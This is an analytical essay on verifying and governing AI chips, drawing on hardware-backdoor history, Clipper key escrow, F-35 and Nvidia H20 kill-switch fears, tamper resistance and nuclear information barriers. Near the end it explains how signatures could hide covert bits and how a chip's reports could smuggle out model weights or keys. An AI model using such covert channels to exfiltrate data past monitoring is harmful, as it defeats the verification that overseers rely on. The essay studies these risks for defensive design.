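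The lack of a confirmed factory trojan is only moderate evidence that such trojans are rare, because an altered mask may leave no paper trail. Secret ownership of a company is easier to trace through contracts, payments and histories written by retired officers. Markoff also reports that a White House review found several "unambiguous, deliberate subversions" of computer hardware, but its author declined to give specifics.

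The record suggests that a verifier should put more effort into checking the designer. The weakness in Crypto AG's machines was in the company's drawings, so a customer who took a machine apart and compared it with the drawings would have found that they matched.

### Why a test function can look like a backdoor

Graham explains that changing a finished design can cost millions of dollars, so makers tend to leave the circuits used for factory testing in place and restrict access to them. A key known only to the maker keeps outsiders from using these circuits but also gives the maker private access.

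A maker can use the same circuit for testing or spying. The two uses differ in what the maker intended, what it told customers and who has the key, none of which a microscope can reveal. Skorobogatov and Woods avoid the question of intent by using a dictionary definition of a backdoor as "an undocumented way to get access" to a computer or its data. By that standard, a forgotten test mode is a backdoor, but an offline licence that can shut down an AI chip is not if the chip's manual describes it.

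A maker accused of hiding a backdoor has to prove that none exists. Ruby Lee, a cryptography expert at Princeton, asked in IEEE Spectrum, "can you test for every unspecified function?" If a hidden circuit responds only to one 128-bit code, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible codes, and a machine trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Taking the chip apart avoids the guessing, but an examiner may still not recognise a deliberate weakness in the design. Super Micro's outside tests had a similar limit, since a clean sample is weak evidence that nobody tampered with a few boards meant for particular customers.

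A maker can still reduce the doubt by listing every test and debug function before it sells an AI chip, saying who holds each key and explaining how a verifier can confirm that each function is off. Any function missing from the list would then count as a breach, so an undisclosed test interface like the one in the Actel chip would have been a breach even if nobody had meant to misuse it.

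## Foreign buyers' fear of being switched off

A chipmaker can list every test function in a chip and still lose a customer who doesn't believe the list. The American government announced that the Clipper encryption chip of the 1990s gave it access to encrypted communications, and the public rejected the chip. Nobody has shown that the F-35 fighter or Nvidia's H20 chip contains a kill switch, yet both have met similar distrust abroad.

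### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993, the White House announced Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police listen with legal authority. It relied on *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes the process:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own unit key. One federal agency stores half of a copy and another stores the other half.
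2. For each call, the two phones agree on a new session key and use it to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip also sends its serial number and a copy of the session key, which it has encrypted with its unit key.
4. Police who have tapped the line take the serial number to the two agencies and ask for both halves of the unit key.
5. They combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

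Neither half of a Clipper key is useful alone. A computer combines the halves by comparing them digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. For example, the halves 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. An agency that holds only 0110 cannot rule out any of the 16 possible four-digit keys. Real Clipper keys had 80 binary digits.

This protected users from one dishonest agency, but both agencies belonged to the same government. In *Clipper Encryption*, an FBI memo to the White House, Sessions (1993) acknowledged that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device. A thief who copied the list could listen to calls, and the government would lose its own access if it lost the list. Sessions also wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and had to create "a strong perception" that they were.

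*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the government asked for public comments on the Clipper chip and received 320, of which two were favourable. Cryptographers, privacy groups and 26 large computer companies objected. By March 1994, 80% of Americans in a CNN/Time poll opposed the chip. Critics did not want the government to hold their keys, and they could not examine the cipher because it was classified. Many also suspected that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. They had some reason to, since EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* cites FBI documents showing that the bureau thought this type of encryption had to be mandatory.

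The chip sold very badly. The FBI memo described a plan for the government to buy 9,000 encrypting phones at about $1,000 each, and CPSR (1994), a group campaigning against Clipper, reported that buyers were expected to purchase 70,000 that year. But only AT&T ever sold a full Clipper product. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer and left most of its phones unopened in storage for over ten years.

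Besides distrust, Clipper faced cheaper competition. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, while software was making encryption almost free. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected Clipper even if its designers had solved the trust and technical problems.

### Why the government dropped key escrow

In 1994, Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while blocking the government's access. Kehl and colleagues call this finding the chip's "final death blow". But the government kept pursuing key escrow in other forms until about 1997, so the flaw can't fully explain why it gave up.

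Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people who had been involved, including government officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners, and concluded that the decisive argument was commercial. Microsoft and other companies warned that foreigners would refuse to buy products the American government could unlock. In 1996, the White House proposed letting private companies hold the keys and allowed exports of somewhat stronger encryption by companies that promised to adopt the system. France supported key escrow, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it, and the European Commission rejected it in October 1997.

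Few people tested the forecast of lost sales. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper was announced, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He suggested that Turkey could have held the keys for products sold there, under the authority of its own courts, but nobody tried this. Baker had defended Clipper in public, so he has a motive to doubt the argument that defeated key escrow, and the lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their influence. The account is still plausible. If it is right, a prediction about foreign customers ended the policy before many of them had been offered the product.

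### What F-35 buyers depend on

Concern about an F-35 kill switch spread in March 2025, when the United States briefly suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It grew in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland. Six of the eight are F-35 customers, as FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter* points out.

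The F-35 program office denied in March 2025 that the aircraft had a kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts it. *Hladna evropska prha za Američane* (2026), from the Slovenian site Siol, also found no evidence of one, but it describes an undisputed dependence on the United States. Software updates and maintenance data pass through ALIS, an American-run network that ODIN is replacing. The network also delivers mission data before a flight, including details of enemy air defenses.

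Buyers also need spare parts. *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 25% of F-35s could perform all their missions in fiscal 2025, even though their owners still had American support. Dnes.bg's *Страх в Европа*, which relays an American commentary, reasonably concludes that the software, maintenance and data links are the real means of control.

Losing support would affect a buyer less suddenly than a kill switch would. A jet with last month's software can still fly, and its owner might have weeks or months to negotiate, borrow parts or find a substitute. A kill switch could ground every jet just as a war began. A week-long offline licence for AI chips falls between the two.

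The United States has already used supply as leverage. It expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defense system. In July 2026, Trump suggested that he might lift the ban on F-35 sales to Turkey (McIntyre, 2026, *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?*).

In October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working properly above about 160 km/h, which disrupted fast drones. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, whose company makes the system, as saying that the US military and the president decide such limits. Reports disagree about who ordered this one, and Marinero's account is a personal newsletter. If it is right, someone remotely restricted an ally's equipment in wartime.

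Israel runs its own software on its F-35s, and Siol describes the country as the only exception to American control of updates. The United States said in 2009 that it would not give the F-35's source code to any partner, even Britain, which had helped pay for the jet's development.

### What the buyers did

Several governments have questioned their dependence on the F-35, but few have acted on those doubts.

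| Country | Statement or decision | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | The defense minister said in March 2025 that unpredictable American policy counted against the F-35; Portugal had not ordered any | Work for European and Portuguese companies |
| Canada | Began a review in March 2025 of its plan to buy 88 | Trade dispute and rising costs |
| Switzerland | Kept the purchase, but decided in December 2025 to buy fewer than the planned 36 | A higher American price |
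| Denmark | The head of parliament's defense committee said in March 2025 that he regretted choosing the jet; the government decided that October to buy 16 more | It already operated the F-35 |
| Netherlands | Kept the jet, though a defense official hinted in February 2026 at changing its software without American approval | He considered it better than its rivals even without updates |
| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft | A preference for spending on European industry |

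CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland as evidence that restrictive terms drive allies away. Spain is the best example, though it also wanted to support European industry. Switzerland cut its order because of price, and its defense ministry had publicly said that nobody could block the jets remotely. Denmark had the strongest reason to fear American pressure, over Greenland, and still bought more jets.

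The Dutch defense official Gijs Tuinman said "you can jailbreak an F-35", as people do with iPhones. The security specialist Ken Munro pointed out that independent researchers can't buy an F-35 to study (Thubron, 2026, *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*). An air force that changed the software would also probably lose future American upgrades. Tuinman's remark is not evidence that the Netherlands could keep its jets up to date alone.

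### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration allowed sales of the chip to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in it. According to CSIS, the regulator cited American experts who had said that such chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. The regulator did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

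Transformer reports that the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced two months earlier, appeared to have fuelled Chinese concerns. Congress had not passed it, and the H20 could be sold without any of the features the bill proposed, but the proposal was enough to make the allegation sound credible.

Chinese officials then reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September 2025, they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. That December, Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200. Analysts doubted that China would let its companies buy it, TRT World reported, but China reportedly approved a first batch in January 2026.

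Fear of a backdoor alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. The H200 and H20 belong to the same generation of Nvidia chips, so a hidden switch in one would make the other suspect too. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and CSIS notes that Beijing had already used American export controls to justify investment in domestic companies. The security concern may be sincere, but it also gives officials a convenient reason to discourage foreign purchases. We therefore can't use lost H20 sales to measure how much the alleged backdoor mattered.

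### Nvidia's argument and its critics

Nvidia answered the allegations in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that any built-in means of disabling a chip is a vulnerability that hackers could exploit. It compares such a feature to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It makes an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as monitoring tools.

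The argument is strong against a remote switch that works on every chip. Hospitals, traffic systems and air-traffic radar use Nvidia's hardware, so anyone who stole the controls could do great damage. The Clipper key list is a fair precedent for this risk. Nvidia is less accurate when it says Clipper's flaws could have helped malicious parties tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let users escape government access but did not let outsiders hear their calls. The equivalent for an AI chip would be a holder bypassing the licence check, which is mainly a problem for the regulator.

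Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checking a chip's location is different from disabling it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location software could not slow a chip, stop it or read its data. Unlike Clipper, it would need no new hardware and no secret government program. This answer is partly convincing, since a signed reply to a ping reveals far less than a recorded phone call.

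The clause the group quotes, like the one in the June 2026 amendment, means only that the bill does not require kill switches, so the group goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. A company could still add one, and the Commerce Department might still require one under another law. The original bill also required a study of further measures, including slowing chips down, and CSIS says the government could have made those measures compulsory within two years. A foreign buyer who expects to use a chip for five years could reasonably worry about what might be required later. A clause prohibiting remote disabling would reassure that buyer much more.

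Nvidia's exception for user-controlled software has been harder to apply since November 2026, when the company made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Those customers know about the tool, but they can't refuse it without risking their supply of chips. Nvidia also signs its chips' firmware, so in principle it could release an update that disabled the chips, although a customer would have to install it. As with the F-35, a buyer can depend on the supplier even if the product has no off switch.

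### What has reassured buyers

The Clipper program tried an *independent audit*. In 1993, a panel of outside experts examined the classified cipher and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Public opposition remained overwhelming, partly because most critics were worried about who held the keys, which the audit did not address. An audit of an AI chip would have to cover the functions that buyers fear, such as remote updates and shut-off.

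*Published designs* are better evidence because anyone can examine them. The NSA published Clipper's cipher only in June 1998, after the program had failed, so nobody knows whether earlier publication would have helped. For AI chips, publishing the code that answers location pings would let a Malaysian buyer confirm that the code contains no shut-off command, though the buyer would still have to trust the rest of the firmware.

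Britain has tried *access to source code* for longer. From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei let British specialists examine the code in its telecommunications equipment at a dedicated center. They criticised the quality of its engineering but did not report finding a Chinese state backdoor. Huawei kept selling to British networks for another decade, but in 2020 the government ordered its equipment removed from 5G networks after new American sanctions threatened the company's supply of chips. Code review seems to have helped Huawei stay in the British market longer, but it could not protect the company from a change in politics.

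*Local control* has the best record, though the evidence is thin. Israel got its own software and became one of the F-35's most committed users. A smaller concession may also have helped keep other partners in the program. Insinna (2019) reported that two partners threatened to quit but stayed. Some partners objected at the time that ALIS sent the United States data they considered their own, and the program developed a filter that let each country withhold some of it.

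AI regulators could offer something similar. Malaysia could run the landmark servers for chips in Johor and share the results with BIS, so both governments would see the same evidence. BIS would need a way to confirm where the servers were, because a landmark in the wrong place would give false distances.

Local control of a shut-off feature is harder to reconcile with enforcement. If Malaysia could renew licences without American approval, it could keep smuggled chips running. One compromise would give each approved buyer a reserve of licences, much as an air force stocks spare parts. A 90-day reserve would keep a data center running long enough after a dispute began to appeal or move important work elsewhere. The United States would also have to wait 90 days to stop a chip that went to a smuggler. That delay seems acceptable for an established cloud company, but not for a new reseller with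 no record.

### Do governance features push buyers to rivals?

The claim that governance features help foreign competitors rests partly on evidence from the 1990s. According to Jarvis and Martin, a government advisory group reported in 1998 that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli encryption companies had benefited from American policy. But they benefited mainly because export controls stopped American companies from selling strong encryption abroad. CSIS blames the Clipper chip itself for commercial losses, but this is hard to support because only one product used it.

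Suspicious encryption customers could also switch suppliers easily, since an industry count in 1993 found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. An air force that wants a stealth fighter has far fewer choices, which helps explain why Denmark ordered more F-35s after complaining about them.

Buyers of AI chips are now closer to Denmark's position. CSIS predicts that European and Israeli chipmakers could gain customers by presenting themselves as neutral, but none of them is yet a major supplier of chips for training frontier models. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind American companies in quality and scale. If rival chips improve, distrust will cost Nvidia more, even if its chips' features stay the same.

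The Center for AI Safety Action Fund predicts the opposite effect. It argues that the United States could safely sell more chips to more countries if it could verify the chips' locations. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where the United States may refuse export licences without verification. A buyer will probably accept a tracked Nvidia chip if the alternative is no Nvidia chip.

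Neither prediction has had a fair test. Analysts might have tested them by comparing orders before and after Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds, but BIS began requiring licences for exports to Malaysia and several other countries 11 days before Nvidia's announcement. If orders from Johor fall next year, it will be hard to tell whether customers disliked the tracking or couldn't get a licence.

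## Who distrusts whom in each case

The buyer in Johor worries about what Nvidia or the American government could do to its chips, while BIS worries about how the buyer could use them. In the defense cases, similarly, some agencies distrusted the maker of the equipment, others distrusted whoever held it, and arms control inspectors had reason to distrust both.

| Case | Maker | Holder | Verifier | Party distrusted | What it protects | How failure shows |
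|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | IBM, then GlobalFoundries | Pentagon | Pentagon | Saboteurs and spies at the factory | Circuits and designs | Lost supply is obvious; sabotage may never show |
| Chip imaging | Any foundry | Buyer | Buyer's laboratory | Foundry | Match with the design file | Mismatch in an image, unless the cells look alike |
| Government attestation | Computer makers | Government agency | Same agency | Hackers, thieves, suppliers | Startup software and parts | Wrong measurement, if anyone checks |
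| Anti-tamper protection | US contractors | Foreign buyer or captor | Pentagon | Holder | Secret technology | Foreign copies or countermeasures, perhaps years later |
| Nuclear weapon locks | US laboratories | American or allied troops | US command | Holder, thieves | Control over use | Someone arms a weapon without permission |
| Military GPS | US contractors | US and allied forces, or a captor | US military | Captor | Access to the signal | An enemy uses the signal |
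| Cryptographic accounts | US contractors | Military units, allies | Central offices, NSA | Custodians, thieves | Equipment and keys | Gap in an inventory; copying leaves none |
| End-use checks | US companies | Foreign buyers | Pentagon or BIS | Holder | Location and use | Missing item at a count |
| Crypto AG | Firm secretly owned by the CIA and BND | Foreign governments | Same governments | Maker, though too few buyers suspected it | Messages | Leaked history, decades later |
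| F-35 exports | Lockheed Martin | Allied air forces | Same air forces | Maker's government | Freedom to fly | Parts or updates stop |
| Warhead inspection | Either side, or both | Country that owns the warhead | Both sides | Each other | Warhead design and an honest result | False pass or leak, possibly unseen |
| AI export enforcement | Nvidia and TSMC | Foreign data center | BIS | Holder | Location, perhaps use | Late or missing reply |
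| AI treaty between rivals | Companies tied to one side | Each side's data centers | Each side | Maker and holder | Honest reports and trade secrets | Possibly nothing visible |

### Does AI governance invert the defense threat model?

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. AI governance reverses the defense threat model in some cases but not in general. The Pentagon held its own chips and feared what a factory might have put in them. In the reversed case, an AI regulator trusts the factory and fears whoever holds the chips. If this were generally true, most of the defense record would concern a different opponent from the one AI regulators face.

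The claim fits the Trusted Foundry program, where clearances and custody records guarded against sabotage at the factory and the chips didn't need protection from the Pentagon. It fits chip imaging for the same reason. It fits government attestation less well because the agency also worries about malware and laptop thieves, but the agency holds the computer and wants accurate reports from it.

The claim fails for anti-tamper protection, permission locks and exported equipment. The Pentagon coats a missile's electronics because a foreign buyer or an enemy may open them, and Kennedy ordered locks for weapons that allied troops could reach. In five of the first ten rows of the table, the verifier distrusts the holder or someone on the holder's staff. This is also the AI regulator's main problem, and defense agencies have been working on it since at least 1960.

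The regulator also only partly trusts the maker. BIS can reasonably trust Nvidia not to sabotage its own location check, but not necessarily to search hard for smugglers among its paying customers.

For export enforcement, the best precedents are the cases in which the holder of the hardware is distrusted. Military GPS is a reason to prefer permissions that expire, and anti-tamper protection is a reason to design the enclosure early. The Pentagon's long use of Trusted Platform Modules is good evidence that attestation can work when the holder cooperates, but almost no evidence of how it would fare against a hostile holder.

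The cases with a distrusted maker matter most for loading device keys, and for any foreign buyer or treaty partner who has to rely on an American design. Those buyers are like Crypto AG's customers, whose secrets would not have been protected even if they had guarded their machines perfectly.

### Devices in hostile hands

Commercial engineers have long built devices to withstand attacks by the people who hold them. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied such devices for decades, observed in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (2001) that people use tamper resistance "precisely where there is mutual mistrust". His examples differ in how much the holder gains from an attack. A phone customer has no real motive to extract the secret key in their SIM card, but a pay-TV subscriber can save or make money by copying theirs. An established cloud company with licensed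 AI chips is more like the phone customer, and a smuggler is more like the pay-TV subscriber who copies the key.

Anderson's view of tamper-resistant hardware improved over time, at least for the best products. In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) concluded that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic". Attackers routinely broke smartcards, and even a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available was vulnerable. In *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter in his textbook *Security Engineering*, he thought that the best modules in banking and government could withstand all known types of physical attack.

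One of those modules was IBM's 4758, the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the FIPS standard. Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware, which was all the certificate covered. But they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, and these let a programmer with ordinary access obtain PINs or keys.

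IBM's 4758 security processor offers a warning for the proposed guarantee processor, which would sit in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip. In 2001, the 4758's banking software came with more than 100 commands, and IBM advertised the set as comprehensive. That made Anderson uneasy, because a security processor is supposed to make some things impossible. A usage meter could work with a handful of commands. The guarantee processor's main attraction is that regulators could reprogram it to enforce many different rules, but this would require far more commands, and each new rule could create another way to extract a secret or a false report.

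Strong tamper protection can also disable working equipment. A module that erases its keys when it gets too cold may stop working during a flight, because an aircraft hold can reach −40°C. Anderson reports buying modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. AI servers also travel by air, so an overly sensitive enclosure could disable a shipment worth millions and lead to a warranty claim.

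Anderson expected physical protection in ordinary products to remain mediocre, because makers spend only what certification requires. He advised engineers to assume that attackers can extract a chip's keys "given some effort" and to concentrate on stopping attacks from scaling. Better cards helped reduce pay-TV losses, but much of the reduction came from legal action against pirates. This supports giving each AI chip its own key and treating prosecution as part of the system.

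He also suggested using such hardware at the factory. If a product needs a credential to work, its designer can issue only as many credentials as the factory delivers products. Any extra AI chips that a foundry secretly made would then lack valid credentials, though this would matter only if the chips needed them to run.

### Which protection is adequate against whom

Applied to the main AI proposals, Ansari's three tiers of attacker lead to roughly these judgements.

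| Feature | Commercial firm | Well-resourced non-state group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | Adequate for chips that report | Adequate against bulk smuggling, weaker for a few chips | Weak |
| Usage counters in current chips | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Offline licence in firmware | Probably adequate | Uncertain | Weak |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Adequate once someone builds it | Probably adequate | Buys time |
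| Tamper-evident seals with inspections | Adequate at declared sites | Adequate at declared sites | Good against large-scale tampering at declared sites |
| Imaging a sample of chips | Seldom necessary | Seldom necessary | Useful against an altered production run, with gaps |

The counters perform poorly in every case because firmware can access them, so even a company that only wants to avoid a fee could plausibly tamper with them. An offline licence performs better because it can build on the H100's existing firmware checks, though these don't stop a physical attack.

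The boundaries between tiers can shift. In 1991, IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. By 2020, Anderson considered this dated because outsiders could rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have. A chip can also pass from one tier of attacker to another. The reseller who diverts it from Johor may have no laboratory, while the company that receives it in Shenzhen might get help from a state one.

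Giving each chip its own key slows down even a state laboratory, unless one chip reveals a flaw that all of them share. Anderson describes this happening with remote car keys, where reverse engineering a few devices led to attacks on whole product lines and a noticeable rise in car theft.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including usage metering and hardware-enforced limits, are among the least mature. This is a much bigger problem for rival governments than for an export regulator. The regulator can start with imperfect tools and improve them as smugglers adapt, but rival governments would have to agree on the tools before either accepted a limit.

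### Inspecting a warhead without revealing its design

Nuclear inspectors have faced the treaty version of this problem for decades, with some success when the question was simple. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors used a detector to measure the pattern of neutrons coming from the missile.

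An inspector verifying the dismantlement of a warhead needs to know that the object is a real warhead and not a dummy. A detailed measurement of its radiation could confirm this but would also reveal the design. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the design is a military secret, and many experts argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing it.

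The usual answer is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains why two rivals find it hard to accept one. The inspector needs *authentication*, confidence that the device is genuine and contains no hidden switch that produces a false pass. The host, the country that owns the warhead, needs *certification*, confidence that the device leaks nothing.

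These needs conflict most sharply after the measurement. The inspector wants to take the device home and open it, while the host wants to keep or destroy it because it may have stored classified data. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) adds that an information barrier moves the verification problem from the warhead to the electronics, which may have backdoors.

One partial solution is joint design. Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007, the first such project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They published the circuit diagrams and software, so both sides could study every part, but a published design doesn't prove that a particular device matches it.

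*Random selection* addresses that gap. Suppose the host builds 20 devices, and the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes the other 19 apart. If the host has rigged one device, it has a 5% chance of being used for the measurement and a 95% chance of ending up in the inspector's laboratory. The host can keep the device that measured the warhead, since the inspector learns what it needs from the others. As with sampled chips, the laboratory still has to recognise a rigged device.

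Signing keys also have to be created in a way that both sides can trust. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), another chapter of his textbook, describes earthquake sensors designed to monitor a nuclear test ban on the other side's territory. Each sensor had to sign its data. If one government had created the key, it could later have disowned an embarrassing report by claiming that a defector had forged the signature. Each sensor therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed the device.

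### An Apple IIe as a trusted inspector

Most prototype barriers have been too complex to check completely. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser found that after about 30 years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides.

One proposal is to use a 1970s processor, the 6502, which has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Its age also helps, because a factory in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor for a kind of inspection nobody had yet designed.

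Their prototype is an Apple IIe home computer connected to a radiation detector:

1. The device measures an object that both sides accept as genuine and stores the result as a template.
2. It measures the object under inspection for two to three minutes.
3. It sorts the gamma rays from each measurement into 12 energy ranges.
4. It adds up the differences between the two sets of counts and compares the total with an agreed limit.

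The comparison uses a standard statistical test, where *M* is the measured count in each range and *T* is the template's count:

*χ² = sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 ranges*

If the template has 400 counts in one range, a measurement of 420 adds 1 to the total, while a measurement of 600 adds 100. Kütt and Glaser set their limit at 100, though real parties would have to negotiate the limit. They took 150 measurements of a radioactive source and 150 of the same source with a weak second source added. The test clearly separated the two groups.

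Kütt and Glaser's prototype is a good demonstration that very simple electronics can take the measurements, but it was used on laboratory sources, not warheads. It also needed two extra circuit cards with ordinary commercial parts, which would need checking too. Each side would also have to confirm that the processor was really an old 6502 and not a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest using X-ray microscopy or finding some way to establish the part's age.

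*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built from separate analog components to avoid complex chips. The circuit counts neutrons only at a few chosen energies, so it never records the full measurement. It is a proof of concept, and there is currently no treaty to use it in because New START, the last agreement that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired.

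### When the chip can't be simple

An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. The argument from age also counts against trusting a treaty-compliant AI chip, because its designers would know exactly who planned to rely on it and what for.

A chip also gives an inspector less to measure than a warhead does. A warhead emits radiation whether or not its owner cooperates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation.

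*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the enclosed guarantee processor act as a trusted third party between states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which, ideally, every country that can make AI chips adds this hardware to them. The hardware would only verify compliance. If one country broke the rules, the others would respond by other means, probably including ending their own compliance. Limiting the hardware to verification should ease fears of a foreign kill switch, but it makes trust in the hardware's reports even more important. For a Chinese-made chip in a Chinese data center, both the maker and the holder would be on the side the United States wanted to check.

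Such a maker could cheat without altering the signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an untrusted designer might misstate a chip's performance. If a chip were twice as fast as its specification, a verifier who calculated its computation from running time would miss half of that computation. To detect this, the verifier could compare the chip with known models or examine its circuits.

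Some of the warhead methods would still work for AI chips. Joint design is realistic for a small security module, which could generate its key after both sides had sealed it. Random selection is also useful, but less so than for warheads. If one side rigs one device out of 20 for a warhead inspection, that device will probably never be used, whereas nearly all the chips that inspectors don't destroy go into service in a data center, including the rigged ones.

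A smaller group of trusted chips would restore much of that advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a jointly trusted data center, perhaps in a neutral country, that would rerun part of each side's declared work and compare the results. Rerunning 0.1% of the work from 100,000 chips would take only about 100 comparable chips, which both sides could choose at random and guard together. But these would still be leading-edge chips from the same few suppliers. Open-source processors are easier to inspect but far slower, and building mutual confidence in the hardware could take years.

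The host would also need to limit what the reports could reveal. Anderson describes an American plan from the late 1970s to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union couldn't target them. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent one signed bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile". Cryptographers found that some signatures could also carry ten hidden bits, enough to identify the silo, because the signer chooses a random number each time. Signature methods without that random number avoid the problem.

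The amount of data matters just as much for AI. Suppose a data center's 100,000 chips each send a 64-byte signature once a day, and a dishonest designer could fill all of it with stolen information. Smuggling out a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 400 years, though a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single signature. The embedded off-switch design sends 160 kilobytes per chip twice a day, so the same data center would send out 32 gigabytes of apparently random numbers daily, enough to smuggle out the whole model in about a month.

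The simplest option is to measure from outside the chip. A basic meter that both sides understood could confirm that a building was drawing almost no power, which would be enough to verify an agreement to keep the building switched off. Monitoring network traffic would need much more complex equipment. Even if a 6502 processor could handle one byte on every tick of its clock, it would be 50,000 times too slow for a 400-gigabit connection. Ansari notes that when chips are running, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation.

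Koopmanschap and Barten would combine several of these methods in monitored facilities, using inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and checks on the chips. If doubts remained, operators would switch the hardware off and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. This is much more intrusive than a location ping, but neither government has to trust every circuit in the other's chips. They still need to know where the chips are. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.
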